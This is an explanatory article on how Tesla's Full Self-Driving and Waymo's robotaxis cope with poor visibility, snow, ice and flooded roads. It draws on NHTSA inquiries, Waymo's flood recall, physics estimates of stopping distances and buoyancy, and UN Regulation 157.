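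The system can't warn of an obstacle its cameras have missed, so it has to alert the driver in response to the fog or glare itself, before an obstacle appears. Suppose a dust cloud across a motorway comes into view 200 m ahead, and a lorry has stopped 30 m inside it. At 70 mph the car is 7.4 seconds from the lorry. It must start braking when it is 2.0 seconds away at that speed, which leaves 5.4 seconds for the system to recognise the dust and issue the alert, and for the driver to respond. If the driver takes 3 seconds, the system has 2.4. NHTSA has asked Tesla for these intervals, from when the obscuring condition first comes into view to when FSD hands over control.

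Glare may leave no time for a handover, because a car can come over a crest or round a bend and suddenly face the low sun. Either the car has to be going slowly enough beforehand to allow time for one, or the driver has to be watching already, perhaps with the same sun in their eyes.

Relying on the driver for an emergency stop also lowers the safe speed. With a 60 m view on a dry road, the safe speed is 97 km/h for a car that brakes by itself after 0.5 seconds and 54 km/h for a driver who takes 3 seconds to start braking.

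### Too many warnings or too few

Tesla could have made its detector more sensitive, but it would then have raised more false alarms. Suppose a car's cameras suffer a dangerous loss of vision once every 2,000 km, and the detector catches 95 percent of these losses but also raises one false alarm every 100 km. Over 2,000 km the driver would get about 21 alerts, 20 of them false, and most people would soon stop taking them seriously. A stricter threshold would make the alerts more believable, but the detector would miss more of the real cases.

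Some of Tesla's changes may have been attempts to manage this. In 2024 the company changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked why, and whether anyone tested the effect on drivers. A silent yellow message reaches only a driver who is looking at the screen, but inattentive drivers need the alert most. The agency has also asked about every change Tesla has made since April 2023 to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking or slowing in low visibility. Each of these changes could have made the ride smoother but also made FSD slower to warn that it could not see.

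A car can also respond in stages, which makes false alarms less disruptive. It could first slow down a little and increase its following distance, then sound a chime if the view does not improve. Slowing by 10 km/h unnecessarily annoys people less than a needless alarm, and it gives the driver more time to react if the danger is real.

### The supervising driver

A person behind the wheel can usually see when fog makes the view poor. The drivers in the nine crashes could be relied on for that judgement only if they were looking at the road and understood that judging the conditions was their job.

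NHTSA doubts the second point in particular. In 2024 it wrote that drivers might not know they were responsible for choosing the operational design domain, which includes deciding whether fog is too thick for FSD. By 2026 the agency thought drivers in the nine crashes may not have known the conditions had impaired the system, or that they had to step in.

Even an attentive driver may not know when the system is impaired, because people judge visibility through the windscreen and the cameras may have a very different view. A driver wearing sunglasses may see the road well while low sun blinds the camera. Electrek adds that moisture can collect inside the camera housing, where the driver would notice it only by looking at the camera feeds. A driver whose car has handled glare without trouble fifty times also has good reason to expect it to do so again.

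Tesla's publicity has not always matched its manual. In a May 2024 email, attached to the agency's first set of questions, NHTSA told Tesla that the company had reposted or endorsed posts showing disengaged drivers. One was about a man who let FSD drive him 13 miles to an emergency room during a heart attack. NHTSA thought such posts could lead people to see FSD as a chauffeur rather than a system that needs the driver's constant attention.

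The 2026 letter lists 15 further examples and asks whether each one is accurate. In one, Tesla states that FSD can drive in whiteout conditions. In another, its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post saying that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Asked whether a driver could text while using the system, Musk answered yes, depending on the surrounding traffic.

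In 2025, NHTSA raised a related concern about a planned Tesla function that apparently involved drowsy drivers. In a partly redacted email, Tanya Topka, who heads the agency's defects office, warned that the function could promote FSD to people unable to supervise it continuously and encourage over-reliance. She also asked how Tesla reconciled the function with manuals that tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

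None of this proves that the drivers who crashed had read the posts or were distracted. Measurements of attention would help, and NHTSA has asked Tesla for its research on how quickly drivers react when FSD needs them, what they understand of its limits, and how hand position affects their ability to intervene. Until such data are public, the crashes are the main evidence. In all nine, a human was legally in charge and did not prevent the collision. Crash reports don't record how often a driver saw the fog, took over and drove on without incident.

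Human supervision would have limits even if drivers paid full attention. Drivers in simulated fog go far too fast to stop within the distance they can see, and there is no obvious reason they would demand more caution from a car than from themselves. If FSD chooses 100 km/h in fog and the driver would have chosen 88, the driver may see little reason to intervene.

### What nine crashes can support

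If crashes like these happen at random at a steady average rate, a count of nine is compatible with a true average of about 4 to 17 over the same period, before allowing for under-reporting.

A larger difficulty is that nobody outside Tesla knows how far FSD drives in glare, fog and dust. Suppose it had covered 5 billion km in the period. If 1 percent of that was in such conditions, nine crashes would mean one every 5.6 million km. If the share was 0.1 percent, it would be one every 560,000 km. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode but not by visibility, so the answer will not show how far FSD drives in these conditions.

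There is also no human crash rate for these conditions to compare with. People crash in glare and fog too, but police reports count different events from this investigation. The investigation includes crashes with any property damage and requires that FSD was running at some point from 15 seconds before the crash. Tesla says FSD is much safer than human driving. A letter from Senator Markey's office (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, calls the analysis behind that claim weak and misleading. An average over all driving would reveal little about fog anyway, since most kilometres are driven in clear weather.

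NHTSA can still judge whether the warning function works without knowing whether FSD is safer than human drivers. It needs to know how often the detector missed a degraded view, including when there was no obstacle in the road. It has asked Tesla for counts of correct, missed and false detections, and for a list of the conditions the system cannot recognise. Tesla can list only conditions in which it has already found failures, so tests in real fog and dust, with an independent instrument recording visibility, would be a better source.

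## Waymo's preparation for snow and ice

Waymo's robotaxis carry no driver who could take over when snow covers the road, so the automated driving system must handle winter conditions or the cars must stay parked. Waymo (2017) dates its cold-weather tests back to 2012. On 1 September 2026 the company opened driverless public rides in Denver, its first service city with regular snow. Most of what outsiders know about the system's winter driving comes from Waymo itself.

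### The October 2025 account

Waymo described its approach to winter driving in October 2025. The company says its software can distinguish between snow, slush, ice and ordinary road surface, and that the car also uses what it "feels" and how other road users behave. When the system detects low traction, it adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking.

Waymo gave no error rates for recognising the surface. In Westword's *Will Denver’s Snowless Winter Affect Waymo’s Rollout?*, Frances Zhu, who studies autonomous systems at the Colorado School of Mines, calls black ice "nearly invisible even to advanced sensors". Black ice is common in Denver because snow that melts by day refreezes at night. Camera methods in published research also recognise ice less reliably at night. A fleet could partly compensate by sharing what its cars see. If one car saw meltwater on a street at 4 p.m., the others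 could assume ice there once the temperature had dropped. Waymo has not said that its cars do this.

A city taxi should detect low grip more easily than a car on a motorway, because it brakes every few hundred metres. A comfortable stop at 2 m/s² uses only a quarter of the grip on a dry road with μ = 0.8. On snow with μ = 0.35 it uses 58 percent, close to the share at which wheel-based methods begin to give usable estimates. On ice with μ = 0.1 the tyres cannot slow the car that quickly, so the anti-lock brakes activate. A robotaxi would detect how slippery a street was soon after turning into it, but would still reach each separate patch of ice without warning.

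Waymo also did not say how much the car slows down. By the stopping-distance formula, a car that reacts in 0.5 seconds needs 18 m to stop from 30 mph (48 km/h) on a dry road. To stop within that distance, it would have to slow to about 34 km/h on the snow and 20 km/h on the ice.

Curtis Walker, who works on transport weather at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, points out in The Denver Gazette's *Waymo’s driverless cars will face big test in Denver* (2025) that the airport's weather station is far out on the plains. The fleet's shared weather reports would therefore be useful in the city, but how fresh they are depends on the size of the fleet. "Dozens" of cars serve 60 square miles (155 km²) of Denver, according to Prentzel's *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday* (2026). If blocks measure 100 by 200 m, that area has about 2,300 km of street, and a fleet of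 50 cars averaging 20 km/h would send a car past any given spot about once every 2.3 hours. The chance that one had passed in the last half hour would be 19 percent. Cars would pass more often on main roads and less often on side streets, where ice lasts longest.

The sixth-generation cars clean their sensors automatically and heat them to keep them clear, which Waymo says lets the cars carry on without pulling over. Snow and slush stuck to a sensor's housing can blind it, so this removes a common cause of lost visibility. Cleaning and heating do not help with snow in the air, and Waymo's account does not cover how a car recognises that the cleaning has failed. Morteza Lahijanian, who develops algorithms for autonomous systems at the University of Colorado Boulder, also wondered in The Denver Gazette whether hail might damage the roof sensors.

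### How snow changes the road itself

A street can be hard to drive after a snowstorm even where the tyres grip well, because snow hides the painted markings and changes where cars can drive. Waymo's maps partly solve this. Before opening in a city, Waymo records the lane markings, stop signs and crossings, so a car can know where a line lies under the snow. The map does not help with a temporary roadworks sign that the snow has covered, and it cannot show where the plough stopped.

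The car also has to work out where it is on the map. Mark Schmelzle, an engineer who rides in automated vans in Minnesota, told The Minnesota Star Tribune (*Waymo is coming. How will robocars deal with wintry Minneapolis roads?*, 2026) that he most often takes control because the van's estimate of its exact position is uncertain. He said a snowbank's edges change during the year, unlike a building's.

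Eran Ofir, whose company Imagry makes driving software that works without maps, expects cars that rely on maps to have trouble in winter storms. He told Smart Cities Dive that a system guided by the objects around it would cope better. He has a product to sell, but a car can go wrong by following a correct map. If ploughs leave 1.4 m of snow along each side of a one-way street with three 3.6 m lanes, drivers will tend to form two lanes in the remaining 8 m. A car that kept to the middle of the painted centre lane would then drive along the boundary between those two lanes and obstruct both.

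Following the traffic solves that problem most of the time. Other cars' wheel tracks also tend to offer better grip. But the tracks may run over a cycle lane, and changing lanes means crossing the ridge between two ruts. If the car brakes while its left wheels are on bare asphalt and its right wheels are on snow, the stronger braking force on the left turns the car to the left.

Snow also narrows streets. A street 9.5 m wide with a row of 2 m wide parked cars on each side leaves 5.5 m for traffic, enough for two cars to pass slowly. If snow along the kerbs pushes both rows out by 0.8 m, only 3.9 m remains and drivers have to take turns. Oncoming cars then each have only half the visible distance in which to stop, so a driver who can see 50 m ahead on hard ice can go only 27 km/h, instead of 41 km/h, and still stop in time. People often settle who goes first with a wave or a flash of the headlights,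 and a driverless car has to recognise those signals and signal what it will do.

Snowbanks hide people, too. Suppose a bank is 1.5 m tall, its crest is 2.5 m to the side of the observer, and someone stands 1 m behind the crest. A driver whose eyes are 1.2 m above the road can see only what rises above 1.62 m, perhaps the top of a tall adult's head. A lidar on the roof, 2 m up, can detect anything above 1.3 m, which includes most adults but not a small child. The roof sensor is an advantage, but the car still needs to slow down. If the child steps into the road 10 m ahead, a car that reacts in 0.5 seconds can stop in time from 33 km/h on a dry road, 24 km/h on snow with μ = 0.35 and 14 km/h on ice with μ = 0.1.

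Waymo says its cars can already identify snowbanks and steer round them, but it is still working on where to let people in and out. According to PhillyVoice's *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall* (2026), the company advises riders who arrive beside a snowbank to tap a "pull ahead" button in the app or contact support.

### Testing with a person in the driver's seat

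In the winter of 2024–25 Waymo tested in Michigan, upstate New York and Truckee, a town almost 6,000 feet (1,800 m) up in California's Sierra Nevada. But in July 2025 David Margines, a director of product management, told Boston's city council that the company had "not yet validated" driverless operation in snow or with snow on the ground. Ben Bauchwitz, a scientist at the research company Charles River Analytics, told Smart Cities Dive that Waymo needed four seasons of data from the north-east before carrying paying riders there.

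The programme then spread to more cities. Waymo's *From the road* (2025) announced plans for a service in Detroit and reported "great strides" in heavier snow, including tests in Michigan's Upper Peninsula. The table shows who sat in the driver's seat in three other cities.

| City | Period | Driver's seat |
|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia | Summer 2025 | A person, driving manually |
| Philadelphia | From December 2025 | A person, with the system driving |
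| Minneapolis | Winter 2025–26 | A person, while the cars collected data |
| Denver | September 2025 to spring 2026 | A person |
| Denver | July and August 2026 | Often empty, with Waymo employees as the only riders |
| Denver | From 1 September 2026 | Empty, with public riders |

Waymo planned to gain experience of snow in Denver, which averages about 57 inches (145 cm) a year. But the winter of 2025–26 was the city's hottest and driest in nearly a century, and the dozen or so Waymo cars there drove in little snow. Bucket List Community News reported that Waymo planned to keep people in the driver's seats for the whole snow season. On 8 July, after the snow had gone, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that driving without them would begin soon.

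Waymo told Denver7 that data from snowier cities would prepare its entire fleet for harsher conditions. That argument is reasonable for recognising slush or detecting a loss of grip, since slush in Minneapolis looks much like slush in Denver. It is weaker for road layout, which in snow depends on how a city ploughs and where its drivers form lanes, and Waymo told PhillyVoice that it was learning "how each city responds to snow".

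On 3 March 2026 Waymo released footage of its cars on wintry streets in Denver, Detroit, Houston, New York, Philadelphia and Washington. The Philadelphia car had an easy drive east along a freshly ploughed Market Street under a light dusting of snow, while the cars in New York, Denver and Detroit faced tougher conditions. A person sat in the driver's seat in Denver and Philadelphia, and New York State law does not allow Waymo to operate without one. Because Waymo chose the footage itself, it shows that the system can manage such streets, but not how often it fails on them.

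Waymo also tests cars on closed courses, where it makes them lose traction on ice, and simulates rare events such as heavy snow in New Orleans. Closed courses could provide measurements that public roads cannot, because engineers can repeatedly prepare the same icy surface and measure how far the car slides. Waymo has described these tests but has not published the results.

### The winter of 2026–27

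Denver may show this winter how Waymo's cars handle snow. Riders there travel in the Ojai, a van with the sixth-generation system. Waymo presents the van as an all-weather vehicle, but its *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) does not mention snow. TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* reports that the company did not say whether the cars would drive in it.

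Waymo's clearest statement of a limit came in 2025, when a spokesman, Ethan Teicher, told Smart Cities Dive that "in the immediate future" the company would treat snowfall as a cautious driver would, and pause if conditions were beyond what its technology could handle. Pausing is still normal for Waymo, which suspended its Bay Area service ahead of a storm forecast in November 2026. In October 2025 the company also promised "clear guidelines" on when its cars would operate in local conditions, but it has not published a figure for them, such as a snow depth or a temperature.

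Pausing service works best when the forecast is right. If snow arrives early, the cars already on the road have to finish their trips or stop. Waymo has compared stopping to a motorcyclist sheltering under an overpass. In 2023, several of its cars pulled over in heavy fog in San Francisco and held up traffic. If snow has narrowed a street to one lane, a single stopped car could block everyone, including the plough.

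### Automated vans in Minnesota

May Mobility, another American operator, runs automated vans in a colder place, the Minneapolis suburb of Eden Prairie. The free service, run with the local agency SouthWest Transit, connects 127 fixed stops, and a person sits behind the wheel. By the company's figures, the system drives about 60 percent of the time, and the service had carried almost 20,000 people by mid-December 2025.

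That share covers all weather, and it drops in winter. During a snowstorm on 9 December 2025 the vans kept running, but people did all the driving. People also take over on very cold days, because the sensors' makers have not rated them for use below 0°F (−18°C). That limit is useful because it can be checked with a thermometer, while "too much snow" is much harder to define and even harder for a car to detect.

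The Minnesota figures show that an operator can keep a winter service going by paying someone to sit in the van until its automation is ready. Waymo gave up that option in Denver when it removed its specialists, so its riders there have no service on days that are too snowy for the system. The Minnesota figures do not show what Waymo's system can do, since the companies use different vehicles and software.

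### The missing measurements

Waymo's impressive crash record does not include driving on snow. Its September 2026 comparison with human drivers covers 270 million driverless miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes there than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 percent. This implies a human rate of about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles.

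By October 2025 Waymo had driven "tens of thousands of miles" in snow. If that means 50,000 miles, and snow makes injury crashes five times as likely, human drivers would have had about one over the same distance. Having no injury crashes would therefore prove very little, even if no one had been on board to prevent them. Under the same assumptions, about 160,000 driverless miles in snow without an injury crash would show with 95 percent confidence that the cars were no worse than human drivers. Fifty cars each driving 200 miles a day would cover that distance in 16 snowy days, so one ordinary Denver winter could come close to settling the question if Waymo lets the cars drive in snow.

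Five sets of figures would show whether the system has winter judgement:

- stopping distances from several speeds on packed snow and on ice, with the tyres that the fleet uses
- the error in the car's estimate of grip just before it brakes, and the share of icy patches it misses
- the speeds it chooses on snow, together with its sight distance at the time
- miles driven in snow with and without a person in the driver's seat, and how often that person had to take over
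- crashes per driverless mile on snow and ice, against human drivers in the same city on the same days

The crash rate is also hard to interpret without the share of snowy hours in which the service ran. A fleet that stays in its depot whenever more than a dusting falls would have an excellent record on snow, while Denver's human drivers did all the difficult driving.

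## Waymo and flooded roads

Forecasters usually predict a snowstorm a day or more ahead, which gives Waymo time to keep its cars in the depot, but a street can flood within half an hour. In 2026 Waymo robotaxis drove into floodwater in San Antonio and Atlanta, and one in San Francisco stopped in front of floodwater and blocked a lane. The San Antonio incident led to a recall. According to Waymo's report on it, the car detected a hazard but responded wrongly.

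### Slowing without stopping

On the night of 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of a San Antonio road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filled in, states that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The current swept the car into Salado Creek. Nobody was hurt. Retrieving the car took most of the following Friday, according to GovTech's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*, reprinted from the San Antonio Express-News.

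Waymo's cars had encountered floodwater before. Another empty car had got stuck in San Antonio about two weeks earlier. The previous September, cars carrying passengers had got stuck during a storm in Phoenix, and Waymo paused service there for three days.

Waymo restricted its operations on the day of the San Antonio accident, and its Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. The recall covers 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation automated driving systems, which are on cars equipped to drive without a human. Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. It said that on higher-speed roads, the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that might be impassable.

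The San Antonio car detected the water but wrongly treated it like fog or ice, where a car can continue safely by slowing down. Deep water floats a car at 10 km/h just as it does at 60, and a slower car spends longer in the current. This failure differs from the one NHTSA alleges in Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which apparently did not detect that its cameras could no longer see.

However, the detection was incomplete, because "potentially" means the system could not tell whether the water was too deep. It may have underestimated the depth, or treated stopping on a fast road as the greater danger. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods* suggests another explanation, that the software had no condition that forced a stop for water. Waymo left the form's cause field blank, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, and each would need a different fix.

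### How much water moves a car

The US National Weather Service warns that most vehicles become hard to control in as little as 6 inches (15 cm) of water. Its *Turn Around Don't Drown* gives the depth of rushing water that carries vehicles away as 12 inches (30 cm) for most cars and 2 feet (61 cm) for SUVs and trucks. Its *Flood Safety for You and Your Family* gives 12 inches for a small car and 18 to 24 inches for larger vehicles.

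The weight of the car explains much of the difference. Water pushes a car up with a force equal to the weight of the water it displaces. Suppose a car has mass m, its body covers an area A, and its underside is a height c above the road. In water of depth h, where h is greater than c, the share of the car's weight that still rests on its tyres is

1 − ρA(h − c)/m

where ρ is the density of water, 1,000 kg/m³. The formula treats the body as a watertight box, so it applies before much water has leaked in. The table uses a heavy electric car (2,200 kg, 4.7 m by 1.9 m) and a small car (1,200 kg, 4.0 m by 1.7 m), both with an underside 15 cm above the road.

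| Water depth | Weight left on the tyres, heavy car | Weight left on the tyres, small car |
|---|---|---|
| 15 cm (6 in) | 100% | 100% |
| 20 cm (8 in) | 80% | 72% |
| 30 cm (12 in) | 39% | 15% |
| 40 cm (16 in) | afloat | afloat |

A current can move a car before it floats, because buoyancy reduces the load on the tyres and therefore their grip. The current pushes on the car's submerged side with a force of about ½ρC_dSv², where ρ is the density of the water, C_d is the drag coefficient (roughly 1.2), S is the submerged area and v is the speed of the water. In 30 cm of water, with a friction coefficient of 0.4, the heavy car would slide sideways in a current of 10 km/h and the small one in a current of 5 km/h, a walking pace.

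In 15 cm of water, a car's full weight is still on its tyres and the main danger is speed. A car that hits water that deep at 64 km/h may aquaplane, so it should slow down. If the water is 30 cm deep, the car should not enter it. The San Antonio car could choose correctly between slowing and stopping only if it knew the depth, or if its software assumed the water was too deep to enter.

### Why a car can't simply stop for water

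The National Weather Service warns that drivers cannot tell how deep floodwater is by looking at it. Lidar helps only a little, because a laser beam that strikes smooth water at a shallow angle mostly reflects away from the sensor. The missing echoes suggest that water is present but don't show how deep it is.

A car with a detailed map could have an advantage over a human driver here. The surface of still water is level, so if the map records the height of the road, the position of the water's edge gives the depth everywhere else. In a dip that curves with a radius R, a pool that extends a distance w along the road has a depth in the middle of

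w²/(8R)

In a dip with a radius of curvature of 2,000 m, a pool 49 m long is 15 cm deep, one 69 m long is 30 cm deep, and one 80 m long is 40 cm deep, which is enough to float the heavy car. The car would therefore have to locate the far edge quite accurately, at a shallow angle and perhaps in the dark. The method would also fail if the road had collapsed or the water was running down a slope. Waymo has not said whether its cars estimate depth in this way.

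A car that can't rule out deep water has to stop, and on a fast road it can be hit from behind. If a robotaxi at 40 mph on a wet road (μ = 0.4) brakes as hard as it can, a human driver following 18 m (one second) behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react will hit it while going 21 km/h faster. If the robotaxi brakes at 2.4 m/s² instead, the same driver can comfortably avoid it.

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, the gentler stop takes 76 m, about the reach of low-beam headlights. A car that detected the water at that distance could stop without endangering the car behind. Waymo's report does not give the distance at which the San Antonio car detected the flood, but the car had enough time to slow down. Even a low-speed collision from behind would usually be better than entering a current strong enough to sweep the car away.

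Stopping also leaves the car in a dark traffic lane, possibly with water rising towards it. A human driver would normally reverse, turn round or take a side street. A robotaxi needs to be able to do the same by itself, or its operator needs staff who can do it promptly.

### Moving the decision to maps, forecasts and staff

Waymo's interim remedy narrowed the operational design domain to make the cars less likely to meet a flood on a fast road. Waymo changed its maps and added "weather-related operational controls". The remedy did not change how the cars respond to water.

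The restrictions have advantages. Waymo could apply them to its whole fleet within a day, since it owns every car, and did not have to solve the problem of judging how deep the water is. Roads that dip towards a creek tend to flood in the same places, so a map can mark them in advance. Staff can also check the forecast for the whole evening, which a car's sensors cannot provide, and keep the cars away before the rain starts.

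But once the car is on the road, its safety depends on both the map and the forecast being right. The restrictions were also aimed at fast roads, so they offered less protection on ordinary city streets. According to TTNews, Waymo said it was working on additional software safeguards. In its reply of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA required Waymo to describe the final remedy in an amended report. Waymo does not appear to have published one by early December 2026.

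### Atlanta floods before the alert

The restrictions failed in Atlanta on 20 May, one month after the San Antonio accident. A weather station in the city measured 4.27 inches (108 mm) of rain between 3:50 and 5:50 p.m., according to AccuWeather's *Multiple Waymos drive into Atlanta floodwaters, marking second incident in a month* (2026). An empty Waymo stalled on North Avenue with water up to its headlights, and someone drove it away the next morning.

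Waymo said its car got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued a flash flood warning, watch or advisory, and before any of Waymo's other internal triggers had taken effect (FOX 5 Atlanta, *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*). The company told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that official alerts are only one of the inputs to its weather monitoring (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026).

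Rain that heavy can flood a road before any procedure that waits for an alert takes effect. Suppose an underpass collects the rain from an area ten times its size and its drains are blocked, as debris had blocked many drains in Atlanta that day. At 54 mm an hour, the average rate at the weather station, the water would be 15 cm deep after 17 minutes and 30 cm deep after 33 minutes. A car could set out on a passable route and reach floodwater before the trip ended.

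Waymo's cars can detect rain and measure how heavy it is, which might have given an earlier warning. The company could in principle have stopped its fleet when the cars detected a downpour, without waiting for a forecaster. It has not explained what its internal triggers were or why they came too late. It also did not answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to a flood that no weather forecast would predict, such as one from a burst water main.

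Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, was a passenger in another Waymo that afternoon. A trip that should have taken 20 minutes took two and a half hours, and the car got stuck three times:

- It tried to pull over for safety and entered a flooded church car park, where a customer service agent had to reverse it out.
- About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, stopped for 5 to 10 minutes and then got out by itself.
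- Under a bridge, it chose the right-hand lane, which had more water, while cars in the left-hand lane were moving through more easily. An agent had to reverse it again.

Knudsen gave a slightly different account in a television interview quoted by The Washington Times (2026), saying that the car did slow down, but less than she expected. Neither account fits the recall well, which covers cars that detect dangerous water on fast roads and slow down markedly. This car was on an Atlanta city street and seems to have missed the water or mistaken it for a shallow puddle, so Waymo may need to improve how its cars detect floods as well as how they respond.

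The car also did not follow the vehicles passing easily on its left, although they were good evidence that the water there was shallower. Most human drivers would have followed them. The trip continued after the first stranding, even though both the car and the agent who reversed it had evidence by then that streets in the area were flooding. A simple rule could have made the car wait on high ground after it got stuck once.

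Waymo told the newspaper that only one car in Atlanta needed recovery and that water had "temporarily waylaid" a handful of others. The company suspended service in Atlanta and then in Texas, where forecasters expected more storms. AP's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026) reports that Waymo attributed the Texas pause to "an abundance of caution" about the forecast.

Reports differ on how many cities were affected because service in San Antonio had already stopped in April. Some count only Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, while The Next Web and The Washington Times also include San Antonio. *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service* (Clayton, 2026) reported that the company expected to restart there in mid-May. *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (Navarro and Clayton, 2026) reported that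 cars were on the city's roads that week, but without riders.

Waymo resumed service in Atlanta on 27 May. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026) reports the company's statement that riders were back in every city where it had paused, but still describes San Antonio as paused.

### San Francisco and the cost of stopping

Six months later, Waymo's cars made the opposite mistake. During a storm on 18 November 2026, water spouted from manholes on San Francisco's Oak Street and flooded two lanes. A Waymo stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes cars could still use (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). Julia Daniel, who filmed it, complained that it was blocking the shallowest of the flooded lanes. The same morning, rider Edward Frazer posted that his car had pulled over more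 than ten times in 90 minutes and that he could no longer reach Waymo's support staff.

Stopping so often may follow from a sensible rule. Let p be the probability that the water ahead is too deep, D the harm done by driving into deep water, and B the harm done by blocking a lane needlessly. Stopping is the better choice when

p > B/(B + D)

If driving into deep water is 1,000 times worse than blocking a lane, the car should stop whenever the chance of deep water exceeds about 0.1 percent. A car that cannot estimate depth can rarely rule out deep water with 99.9 percent confidence, so in a storm it will stop at nearly every large pool. A better depth estimate would let it drive through shallow water without raising its risk of entering deep water.

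The harm from blocking a lane also grows when many cars stop at once. Suppose 200 robotaxis each stop ten times in 90 minutes, and each stop takes an employee three minutes to resolve. That is 100 hours of work, enough to keep 67 people busy for the full 90 minutes. On an ordinary day, a robotaxi operator needs only a fraction of that staff. Human drivers decide about each puddle for themselves, so they don't have to wait in a queue for a decision during a storm.

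Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), but it did not pause the service until about 11 a.m., about 40 minutes after the scene on Oak Street. Another of its cars was disabled at Bayshore Boulevard. Reducing the fleet limits how many cars can get into trouble, but it does not make the remaining cars better at handling flooded roads.

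Waymo stopped its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, before the next storm arrived. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) lists the company's reasons as forecasts of severe rain, unusually high "king tides" and public safety advisories. The company said it was acting "proactively", while *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that the city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said Waymo had agreed to pause. Lurie said the pause would be indefinite (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*), and no restart date seems to have been public by early December.

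Deciding whether to drive at all is part of human judgement about bad weather, and here Waymo's staff decided well. The city had asked people to avoid nonessential travel, and a careful driver would also have stayed off the road. But a pause stops every car in a region for hours or days, including cars on hills that will never flood. It also requires a forecast early enough for the cars to get off the road, which was available for the Bay Area storm but not for the Atlanta downpour.

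That November, California also temporarily barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, for reasons unrelated to weather. Three of the cars had entered an active construction zone, and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were forming a blockade on Interstate 280. Waymo had already limited its freeway driving in the spring, and NHTSA lists a separate recall for software that may let a car drive into a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed.

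### People drive into floodwater too

Human drivers often make the same mistake as the San Antonio car, which detected the flooded road and drove in anyway. The National Weather Service explains that people decide against a detour because they believe they can get across. On the afternoon when Waymo's cars got stuck in Atlanta, floodwater submerged several human-driven cars on the city's main downtown motorway. In San Francisco, firefighters rescued two people from cars in floodwater about 15 minutes after the Waymo blocked Oak Street.

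The table shows how many of the people who died in US floods were in vehicles. The 2025 figures come from the National Weather Service's *2025 Flash Flood / River Flood Fatalities* (2026). The 2021 to 2023 figures are the service's counts of people who were driving, as given in the Butler Eagle's *Driving a leading cause in flooding fatalities*.

| Year | Flood deaths | In vehicles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
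| 2021 | 146 | 79 | 54% |
| 2022 | 105 | 39 | 37% |
| 2023 | 79 | 42 | 53% |
| 2025 | 230 | 66 | 29% |

The share of flood deaths that happened in vehicles was low in 2025 because of Texas, where most of the 144 people killed were at campsites, in homes or elsewhere outside a vehicle. In the rest of the country, 46 of the 86 deaths were in vehicles, or 53 percent, close to the share in 2021 and 2023. The National Weather Service cites the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as finding that more than half of flood-related drownings happen when someone drives into hazardous water.

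These figures show that the average driver sets a low standard, but not whether Waymo meets it. Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, and the four years in the table average 57 deaths a year, or one for every 58 billion miles. That is more than 200 times the 270 million driverless miles in Waymo's comparison with human drivers, so the absence of flood deaths in its cars is no evidence either way. Strandings are more common and would be a better measure. A fair comparison would need to count how many human drivers got stuck and how many got through on the same streets in the same hour.

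A careful and competent driver would have turned round in San Antonio. This should be easier for a machine, which doesn't get impatient about delays or detours. But when its software gets the decision wrong, every car in the fleet is liable to make the same mistake. Human drivers judge the same road differently, and one who turns back can warn the next.

A pause protects Waymo's passengers only if they then stay off the roads or travel more safely by other means. Knudsen finished her journey in the same storm, in an Uber with a human driver. If most riders do the same, a pause means that human drivers, who also often misjudge floodwater, have to judge it instead of Waymo's cars.

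## What United Nations rules require when conditions worsen

In the United States, Waymo largely decides for itself when the weather is too bad for its cars. In many other countries, an authority must approve an automated driving system before anyone can sell it. These authorities apply common rules from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body.

In 2020 the forum adopted Regulation 157, which sets fixed distances and braking rates for cars that drive themselves on motorways but can call on a human driver. On 24 June 2026 it adopted rules that also cover vehicles with no driver to call. These rules require the maker to show with evidence that its system is safe, instead of setting fixed distances and braking rates.

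### Two maximum speeds

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate without supervision on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions. The original text limited them to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since 4 January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h, but only for systems that can change lanes by themselves to reach a safer stopping place.

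Under the regulation, the manufacturer declares a "specified maximum speed" for "optimum conditions". While driving, the system must also set a "maximum operational speed", which depends on "the capability of the sensing system as well as the environmental conditions". At any speed up to this operational maximum, the car must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or before a blocked lane. This requirement is similar to Ohio's assured-clear-distance rule for human drivers.

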